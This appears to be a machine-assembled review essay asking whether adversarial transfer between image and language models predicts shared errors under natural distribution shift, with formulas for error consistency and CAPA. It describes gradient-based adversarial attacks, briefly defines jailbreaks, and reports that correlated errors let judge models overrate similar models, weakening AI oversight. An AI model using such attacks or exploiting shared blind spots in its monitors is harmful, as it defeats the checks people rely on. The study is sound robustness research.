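# Does adversarial transferability predict correlated errors under natural distribution shift?

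## Adversarial transfer, natural shift and shared errors

Adversarial transfer is the tendency of an input altered to fool one machine-learning model to fool others as well. Correlated error is the tendency of different models to get the same ordinary inputs wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Whether adversarial transfer predicts correlated error matters most when data differ from the training data, because accuracy usually falls and correct answers to check the models against are scarce.

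### Adversarial examples and their transfer

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower a loss, a score that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. An attacker can turn this calculation around: keep the parameters fixed, work out for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss, and move every pixel a small step in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method:

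$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters, $J$ the loss, and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel value. In the best-known example, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but after a change too small for a person to see, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with high confidence. Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed.

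The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) add in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that the input should still look valid to a human, which excludes the trivial attack of painting over the picture.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples in deep networks and found that they often transfer between networks. They made examples against one network, the source model, and tested them on others, the target models. Some target models had different numbers of layers or other training settings, and some were trained on entirely separate data. The transfer rate is the share of the source model's adversarial examples that also fool the target model. On MNIST, a standard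 set of handwritten digits, examples made against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. In the opposite direction, the rate was 6.6%. Somewhat larger random noise fooled neither network, so the effect was real, but it was partial and depended on which network was the source.

Later attacks transfer far better, and the rates vary widely between pairs of models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings. Images made with one widely used attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time. The same images fooled ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different internal design, 14.5% of the time. A stronger attack on ResNet-50 raised these rates to 84.6%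 and 46.3%. A transfer rate therefore depends on the source, the target, the attack and the limit on the size of the change, so comparing pairs of models means little unless the attack and the limit stay fixed. Attacks can transfer well between nearly identical models. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test five networks that shared one design and differed only in training settings. An attack developed against one network reproduced 82% to 91% of that network's errors on the other four.

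An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label the attacker chose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured both on 100 photographs that all five of their models classified correctly. Untargeted attacks built on one model made another mislabel 61% to 95% of the altered images, depending on the pair. Targeted attacks made the second model give the chosen label only 0% to 4% of the time. When Liu and colleagues built targeted attacks on four models at once, the fifth model gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases.

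The gap matters when transfer is used as evidence that two models are similar. A target model can fail an untargeted test just because the perturbation has degraded the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) makes this objection to the usual limit of $\epsilon = 16/255$. That limit is more than twice the 0.007 of the panda example, even after allowing for different scales, and is large enough to damage content that any model would need. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues uses the same limit. There, the one-step fast gradient sign method fooled VGG-16 (54.6%) more often than ResNet-50 (49.2%), the model whose gradients it used. VGG-16 may just be the more fragile network, but general image damage explains the result at least as well as a weakness specific to the two models. A shared targeted error is harder to explain by general damage, since there are 1,000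 possible labels.

### Natural distribution shift

Natural distribution shift is a difference between training data and later inputs that arises without an attacker, such as a change of camera, place, date or topic. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness.

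The mildest well-known natural shift is ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories on which most research classifiers train. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure as faithfully as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers similar labelling instructions to collect 10,000 new test images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to researchers having tuned their models to the old ones.

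ObjectNet differs more from the training photographs. It shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on those classes without retraining it.

The third example is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practical use. In one, a model learns to identify 182 animal species in photographs from some automatic wildlife cameras and is then tested on photographs from other cameras, with different backgrounds, angles and light. Its macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, dropped from 47.0 to 31.0. In another, a model that detects tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% of the time on slides from a new hospital.

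Accuracy can fall under distribution shift partly because the test images are harder for any model, so the size of the fall does not measure the effect of the shift alone. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat: if it grows more densely in the test region, the ears are harder to pick out even for a model trained there. The same caution applies to shared errors, because hard images make models fail together even when the models have nothing special in common.

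Synthetic corruption, such as added noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy file compression, differs from both natural shift and attack. It alters the image, as an attack does, but does not target any model's weak points. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) counts common corruptions as naturally occurring shifts, so its results about "natural" robustness may concern blurred copies of existing photographs. ImageNet-A is also a borderline case, because it consists of real, unmodified photographs but includes only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues class it as a special kind of natural shift. It is a poor choice for studying shared errors because one model's mistakes determined which images it contains.

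Shift is harder to define for language models. The simplest case is a text classifier trained for one task on a known dataset. Three of the WILDS datasets roughly fit this description: predicting star ratings from new customers' reviews, completing code in software projects absent from the training set, and detecting toxic comments, where the concern is accuracy on comments that mention particular demographic groups. On the toxic comment task, accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst group. The text classifiers in those experiments used DistilBERT, which is small by current standards. A general-purpose language model is trained on an enormous mixture of text, often one its developer has not described in detail, and most benchmarks for such models are collections of questions with no stated relation to that mixture. A low score may reflect a shift or just hard questions. Shift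 can still be defined for these models as, for example, events after the end of the training data, a language or profession that the data scarcely cover, or, for a model with additional training on one task, inputs unlike those of that task. Attacks also differ. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, so success is judged by compliance rather than by a wrong label.

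### Why a link would be useful

People often use several models to check one another. For example, a second classifier reviews the first, or a system acts only where a majority agrees. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong on the same inputs. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of inputs. Both are wrong on 1% of inputs if their errors are independent, but on 10% if their errors coincide, in which case the second model catches none of the first one's errors. Each model's accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

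The direct way to find out whether models share errors under natural shift is to count their joint mistakes on data from the new conditions, which requires correct labels for that data. These labels are scarce. Koh and colleagues could not train and test a model wholly within the new domain, the cleanest comparison, for any of their datasets because they had too little labelled data from that domain. In their poverty-mapping task, the labels come from expensive household surveys, and the model is meant for countries that lack them. A hospital about to install two tumour detectors has no labelled slides from next year's scanner.

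A tester can measure transfer now, on data that already have labels. Liu and colleagues used 100 images. If pairs of models with a high transfer rate also share natural failures, a buyer could screen out redundant checkers before the new conditions arrive. The usual attacks compute gradients, so the tester needs the internals of at least one of the two models, but only answers from the other.

### The question stated precisely

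Across pairs of models, does a higher transfer rate go with more error overlap on naturally shifted inputs, beyond what the models' accuracies explain?

The unit of analysis is a pair of models, A and B, and $T(A \to B)$ is the transfer rate with A as the source. The reverse rate can be quite different. For example, GoogLeNet correctly classified 11% of the adversarial images made against ResNet-152, while ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of those made against GoogLeNet. A single number for the pair therefore has to combine both directions, for instance by averaging them. Error overlap is how often the two models are wrong on the same inputs, and there are several ways to correct it for accuracy. The simplest subtracts the overlap expected by chance, $e_A \times e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two models' error rates.

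Correcting error overlap for accuracy matters because weak models share many errors by chance. On ImageNetV2, the early network AlexNet is wrong 56% of the time, so two unrelated models with that error rate would both miss about 31% of the images. The best model in the same test is wrong 27.8% of the time, and two unrelated models with that error rate would both miss about 8%. Weak models may also be easier to fool with attacks made for other models. If so, transfer and raw overlap could rise and fall together across a collection of models just because some are less accurate, even if the models have no weakness in common.

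A similar but better-studied question is whether a model that withstands attacks also keeps its accuracy under natural shift. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, including attacks, at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shift. Because they scored each model separately, this result does not show whether two fragile models misclassify the same photographs. Attacks do not always transfer between fragile models either. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues constructed a version of the MNIST digits on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

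There are two opposed views on whether pairs of models that share adversarial weaknesses also make the same errors under natural shift. One is that such models have learned the same imperfect cues from their data, so they will also fail together when ordinary inputs no longer fit those cues. The other is that adversarial attacks expose failures that ordinary inputs almost never trigger, so shared weaknesses reveal little about which new photographs or documents two models will both get wrong.

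Most of the researchers cited on either side argue for part of one view and have not tried to answer the whole question. No known study has measured both adversarial transfer and shared errors on the same pairs of models under natural shift. Tramèr and colleagues showed that different models draw the boundaries between classes close together, both in the directions an attack takes and in the direction of a real image from another class, but they used MNIST digits and a malware dataset, without a shift. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports that attacks transfer better between models whose ordinary predictions match more often, with a proof for linear models, but it measures that agreement on the original data. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) connects adversarial examples to a model's errors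 on noisy images, which are corruptions rather than natural shift. The evidence from Taori and colleagues is the most extensive of these and does involve natural shift, but it evaluates models one at a time rather than in pairs.

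## How much models' errors overlap beyond what accuracy explains

### Error consistency

Subtracting the chance overlap $e_A \times e_B$ from the observed overlap leaves a number that is hard to compare between pairs. An excess of two percentage points is large for two models that are each wrong 3% of the time and small for two that are each wrong 40% of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two human raters agree. Their measure, error consistency, divides the excess agreement by the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

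$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two models with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ would reach if their errors had nothing to do with each other:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

κ is 0 when the two models agree as often as expected by chance, negative when they agree less often, and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs.

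If two models each classify 800 of 1,000 images correctly and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 40 images. If both are wrong on 120, their errors overlap more than their accuracy explains.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only A wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Only B wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |

Expected agreement is 0.68, observed agreement is 0.84, and κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. B is right on 80 of the 200 images that A misses, but would be right on 160 if the errors were unrelated.

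κ is also a rescaled version of the simple excess. If $j$ is the share of inputs that both models miss, then

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(j - e_A e_B)}{e_A + e_B - 2 e_A e_B}$$

The benefit of adding a second model can change under distribution shift even if κ stays the same. If a shift lowers models A and B from 80% to 60% accuracy each and κ stays at 0.5, joint errors rise from 12% to 28% of inputs, and the share of A's errors that B gets right falls from 40% to 30%. A study of shift therefore has to report joint errors as well as κ.

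### Overlap on ordinary test images

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied shared errors to explain why researchers had not overfit their models to the original ImageNet test set despite years of reuse, as Recht and colleagues had found. They proposed that the models are so similar that each new one adds little chance of overfitting.

Across all 2,145 pairs of the 66 ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues collected, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of 50,000 images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Those averages imply a κ of about 0.6. The average accuracy was 75.6%, so two typical models would both miss about 17% of the images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore repeat about 69% of the first one's errors.

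Raw agreement can mislead when accuracy is high. Mania and colleagues also compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an automated architecture search. These averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed 97.5% of the time, far more often than the ImageNet models. But two models that accurate would agree 93.8% of the time even if their errors were independent, so κ is again about 0.6.

All 66 ImageNet models correctly classified the same 27.8% of the images and misclassified the same 4.7%. If the models had erred independently and every image had been equally hard, almost no image would have fallen into either group. Evidently, some images are easy or hard for every model.

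### Item difficulty

Item difficulty, or how often models in general miss a given input, can produce a high κ by itself. Suppose that 20% of images are hard and any model misses each with probability 0.8, while it misses each of the rest with probability 0.05. Each model's error rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, as before. If two models' errors are independent given the image, both miss a hard image with probability 0.64 and an easy one with probability 0.0025. Over 1,000 images, that gives 128 + 2 = 130 joint errors and a κ of about 0.56, higher than for the pair in the table.

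The general rule is short. If $d$ is the probability that a model misses an image, the joint error rate is the average of $d^2$, which equals $e^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$. Therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{e(1-e)}$$

For two such models, κ measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the test set and nothing about the pair.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, showed that ImageNet is close to this case. They first trained variants of one small network, ResNet-18, changing one thing at a time, such as the optimiser, learning rate, initial weights, order of the training images or architecture. Each variant's κ with the base network was near 0.7, whatever they changed. Changing the architecture affected κ about as little as random variation in the hardware's arithmetic did. All 13 networks were right on the same 48.2% of the images and wrong on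 the same 14.3%.

Meding and colleagues then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network that uses only small image patches, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. They found that 46.0% of the images were "trivial" (at least 10 models were right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (at least 10 were wrong). When they removed both groups, κ on the remaining images fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero.

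The size of that fall calls for some caution because Meding and colleagues used the same models to choose which images to remove and to measure agreement. The filter removes only images on which the models agreed. With three models, one model would differ from the other two on every remaining image, so two of the three pairs would disagree on each. The effect is much weaker with 11 or 13 models because, as Meding and colleagues note, two models can still agree on the remaining images. It still pushes κ down, though. A cleaner test would use one set of models to filter the images and another to measure agreement.

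An image may be difficult for models because it is blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, or because every model has learned the same misleading cue. The second case is a shared weakness that adversarial transfer might reveal, but counting how many models fail on an image doesn't distinguish the two cases. Meding and colleagues found some evidence that difficulty is not specific to networks. When people were shown two images and asked which would be easier for a network, they chose correctly 81% of the time. Wrong labels, which affect about 6% of ImageNet test images by one estimate they cite, explained little of the pattern.

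The argument matters less for comparing pairs of models, because a weakness common to every model raises κ for every pair and so cannot explain why one pair shares more errors than another. Only images that some models classify correctly and others don't can explain that difference, and they make up about 40% of the ImageNet test set.

### Out-of-distribution images

Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to images unlike the training data. They compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with one another and with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Three of the image sets were altered photographs: black silhouettes, line drawings made by an edge detector, and "cue conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Both the networks and the people had to assign each image to one of 16 broad categories, such as car or dog.

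On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. Meding and colleagues report average κ values between networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67. Networks from the same design family agreed somewhat more, but the highest value for any pair, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Networks agreed little with people. On the cue conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50.

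Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks use similar strategies, though they noted that similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for this. They also expected little benefit from combining such networks in an ensemble. Some researchers use the gain from an ensemble as a stand-in for low error overlap. The silhouette and line-drawing sets had only 160 images each, so two unrelated models can score about 0.15 above or below zero by chance.

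Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the line-drawing data and raised two objections to κ. The first is that κ has a ceiling when two accuracies differ. If $d$ here stands for the difference in accuracy, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

When two accuracies differ by 20 percentage points, κ cannot exceed 0.62, and the limit is lower for some pairs. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, κ is only 0.41 even when the better model errs only on images that the worse one also misses. In the silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so an average person and an average network could have reached a κ of at most about 0.56. Some of the gap between people and networks therefore comes from differences in accuracy, whose effect κ is supposed to remove.

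The second objection is that two models can make the same errors because they favour the same answers. If both label an image "dog" whenever they are unsure, their errors will match even if they rank the images quite differently. Qian and colleagues traced much of the high κ between networks to the way Geirhos and colleagues turned 1,000 ImageNet labels into 16 categories, by averaging the probabilities of all the labels within each category. This biased the networks towards some categories and lowered their accuracy. When Qian and colleagues instead fitted a new classifier to each network's internal activations, the high agreement between networks largely disappeared. On a separate set of 3,200 pictures of objects placed on natural scenes, κ between networks averaged 0.23, about the same as the 0.22 between two monkeys whose brain recordings they analysed in the same way.

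Decision variable correlation compares two models' activations rather than their final answers. For each pair of categories, it finds the direction in each model's activations that best separates them, measures how far along that direction each image falls, and correlates these positions between the two models. A shared bias towards one category shifts all the positions but doesn't change the correlation.

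The ceiling on κ is a serious problem for tests that rank model pairs by it, because two models with unequal accuracy score low even when the worse one makes every error the better one makes. The bias objection depends on where the bias comes from. If the researchers introduced it when they converted the labels, we learn little from the high κ. If two deployed classifiers overuse the same label, their shared errors are real, and a measure that removes the bias would hide them. Fitting a new classifier to a model's activations also changes what is being tested, from the errors the model makes in use to the information in its inner layers.

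A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and others, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, extended the comparison to more models. According to Qian and colleagues, it too found far higher κ between networks than between people, and it found that models trained on larger and more varied data make errors more like people's. Qian and colleagues suggest that the second finding partly reflects the ceiling on κ, since those models are also closer to people in accuracy on such images. The test images they mention, line drawings and silhouettes, are again altered pictures.

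Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that many of the older altered images are no longer out-of-distribution for current models. Blur, noise and compression all occur in LAION, a huge collection of web images, so a model trained on it has already seen them. The team designed six artificial distortions unlikely to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or shifting parts of it sideways in coloured bands. They tested 58 models and 19 people, and used κ to compare the models' errors with people's rather than with one another's.

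None of these studies tested natural shift. Geirhos et al. and Li et al. used synthetic changes, and Mania et al. and Meding et al. used ordinary test images without a shift. The synthetic results may carry over poorly to natural shift. A silhouette has no texture or colour, so all networks that depend on texture will fail on it together. Photographs from a new wildlife camera still contain texture, colour and shape, and networks could weigh those cues differently.

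### Giving the same wrong answer

κ records only whether each model is right. Suppose two models miss the same 200 images. If they give different wrong labels every time, κ is 1, and if they give the same wrong label every time, κ is also 1. For a system that acts when its models agree, these are opposite situations. In the first, the disagreement exposes every error, and in the second, the agreement hides every error.

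The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of inputs missed by both models on which they give the same wrong answer. It is the closest counterpart of targeted transfer on natural inputs. It does not measure how many inputs both models miss, so it complements κ but cannot replace it.

The baseline depends on the number of possible answers. On questions with four options, two models that both miss and pick at random among the wrong options agree one time in three. However, wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If 75% of wrong answers go to one option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two models that choose independently agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time. A tempting option therefore raises agreement even between models with no particular similarity, just as a hard image raises κ.

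Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in one number for multiple-choice questions, which they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). The formula has the same shape as κ, but both terms change. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns:

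$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_A(o)\, p_B(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions and $O(x)$ the options of question $x$. Chance agreement uses $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones:

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_A \bar p_B + (1-\bar p_A)(1-\bar p_B)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

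Unlike κ, CAPA depends on whether the models choose the same wrong option. If the two models with 120 joint errors were answering four-option questions and gave each chosen option a probability of 1, CAPA would be 0.54 if they chose the same wrong option on all 120 and 0.19 if they never did. κ would be 0.5 in both cases.

The probabilities matter when models are unsure. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that assigns 0.49 and 0.51 to two possible answers and another that assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers disagree completely, although the models are almost identical. The downside is that CAPA gives two identical models a score below 1 whenever they are uncertain, since independent draws from the same probabilities do not always match. CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, so tempting options raise it just as they raise the same-wrong-answer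 rate, and neither measure removes item effects.

### Language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The first had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The average rate over pairs of models was 0.423, compared with 0.127 if models chose randomly among the wrong options. The second, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The average there was 0.60, against a random baseline of one third. The rate exceeded the baseline for every pair on the first leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

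Some pairs of models were almost indistinguishable, such as Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. These two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

They then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair goes with a higher rate when the others stay fixed. On the first leaderboard, the rate was 0.066 higher for models from the same company and 0.076 higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also had higher rates. On Helm, the predicted rate was 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 when both were one standard deviation more accurate. On the first leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added only about 0.05. Using CAPA, Goel and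 colleagues also report that leading language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The rise in error overlap with accuracy has at least two possible explanations. More accurate models may be converging on the same misconceptions. Or their shared errors may come from a different set of questions, since strong models miss mainly those with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, while weak models miss all sorts. When the key is wrong, two strong models that both choose the correct answer can be counted as sharing an error. Comparing pairs of models on the same questions, after rechecking the answer keys, would separate these explanations.

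In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 jobs, or 1,800 combinations. Kim and colleagues defined a model's error as the gap between its rating and a human's, and these errors correlated at about 0.65 between models. This figure is weaker evidence than the others because the models' errors are measured against the same human's ratings, so any quirk in the human's judgment enters both models' errors and makes them look correlated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

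When one model grades another, overlap in their errors can inflate the score. In Kim and colleagues' data, a judge that used its own answers as the answer key overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across the nine judges, the partial correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received, controlling for the model's accuracy, was 0.35 to 0.65.

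Newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 0.60. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it will be higher than a pairwise rate computed from the same answers. In the example with one tempting option, the share would be 75% and the pairwise rate 59%.

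Their voting result is easier to interpret. The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Weak models can pull a vote below the best model, but not by this much if errors are independent. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority vote of 15 such models with independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

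The questions explain some of this. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest and found that two depended on a document the models were not given, one concerned a 2024 court ruling that they think postdates the training data, and one had an error in its answer options. The court ruling question is a small example of natural shift, and 14 of the 15 models got it wrong.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups followed ability rather than company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is partly because their measure does not correct for accuracy. Given the models' accuracies, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of the questions by chance, compared with 70% for Opus and Sonnet. Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models got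 wrong, found that models from the same company agreed more.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether language models' errors overlap because the models lack the same knowledge. If so, questions that need the same knowledge should be right or wrong together across models, beyond what each model's general skill and each question's difficulty would produce. Ali gave 500 four-option questions to 24 models and found a group of questions that fit this pattern, but these questions shared the letter of their correct answer. Most of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions.

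Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the options in all four positions. This left a marginal excess, which disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test would probably miss weaker patterns, because in simulations it found a second skill half as strong as general skill only about a fifth of the time. Ali scored only whether answers were right, so his result does not contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that models choose the same wrong options. But it shows that some of the overlap on multiple-choice tests comes from the format, and that part may not appear when the same models answer in free text.

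## The case that shared adversarial weaknesses reveal shared errors

The strongest version of the argument starts from the claim that models that learn a task from similar data pick up similar cues, including some that people cannot see. A small adversarial change works by altering those cues, so an attack made against one model fools another to the extent that both rely on the same ones. The models also use these cues on ordinary inputs. When a new camera or hospital makes a cue unreliable, every model that depends on it will make mistakes, mostly on the same inputs. Pairs of models with a high transfer rate should therefore also have a high error overlap under natural shift.

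There is good evidence that ordinary classifiers use fragile cues, and some evidence that sharing these cues helps attacks transfer between classifiers. There is much less evidence that natural shifts disturb the same cues that attacks do.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data rather than accidents of training. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct label:

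$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can make it predict the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not.

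To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled to a person. They took a CIFAR-10 training photograph of, say, a dog, altered it very slightly until an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these altered images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. Because the visible content of the training images no longer matched their labels, the new network could do well only by using the patterns that the alterations had added.

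They chose the new labels at random in one version, and in the other gave each class the next label on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learns what dogs look like will label normal photographs of dogs as frogs. As a control, they repeated both versions with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had been trained on attacked images and so relied less on non-robust features. The table gives the new network's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10% and training on the original data gives 95.3%.

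| New labels | Images altered to fool an ordinary model | Images altered using an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 5.8% |

The 25.2% suggests that the attack also leaks a little information into the visible features, an effect that Gabriel Goh measured separately. This leak cannot easily explain the 43.7%, because in that version the visible features point to the wrong answer. The control network did learn the visible features, since it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the networks trained on altered images reached 87.9% and 64.4% accuracy.

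Ilyas and colleagues also tested the two CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with a mild natural shift. The network trained on random labels scored 55%, and the one trained on shifted labels scored 44%, about the same as on the original test set. Both scored higher than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict. This supports the claim that non-robust features help networks classify ordinary images, including images outside the original data. It gives less support to the claim that shifts break these features, since this shift did little damage.

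The same experiment also tests whether attacks transfer because models share non-robust features. If they do, architectures that easily learn ResNet-50's non-robust features should also be easy to fool with ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The architectures that then did better on normal photographs were also the ones that ResNet-50's attacks fooled more often after ordinary training. The pattern held for targeted attacks, whose success is hard to explain by general image damage. However, the evidence comes from only five architectures and one source model. Some architectures may learn any subtle pattern more readily, and so be more vulnerable to attacks from every source. Repeating the experiment with a different source model would test this, because the ranking of architectures should change if the result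 depends on similarity between particular pairs of models.

### How one feature can cause both failures

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed classifiers for Gaussian data, and a small example of that type illustrates the argument. Suppose each input consists of two measurements. The first, $x_1$, averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variance 1. The second, $x_2$, averages +0.1 and −0.1, with variance 0.01. They are equally informative because each class average lies one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier chooses the class by the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$ and is wrong 7.9% of the time.

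An attacker who lowers $x_2$ by 0.2 lowers the total by 2, enough to bring a typical positive input to the boundary. A new camera that records $x_2$ as 0.2 too low also lowers the total by 2, but for every input. The error rate rises to about 25%, and almost all the errors fall on the positive class. Any two models that learned these weights would make the same mistakes. A model that used only $x_1$ would be wrong 15.9% of the time with either camera, and the attack on $x_2$ would not affect it. With the new camera, its κ with the models that use both features would be about 0.2.

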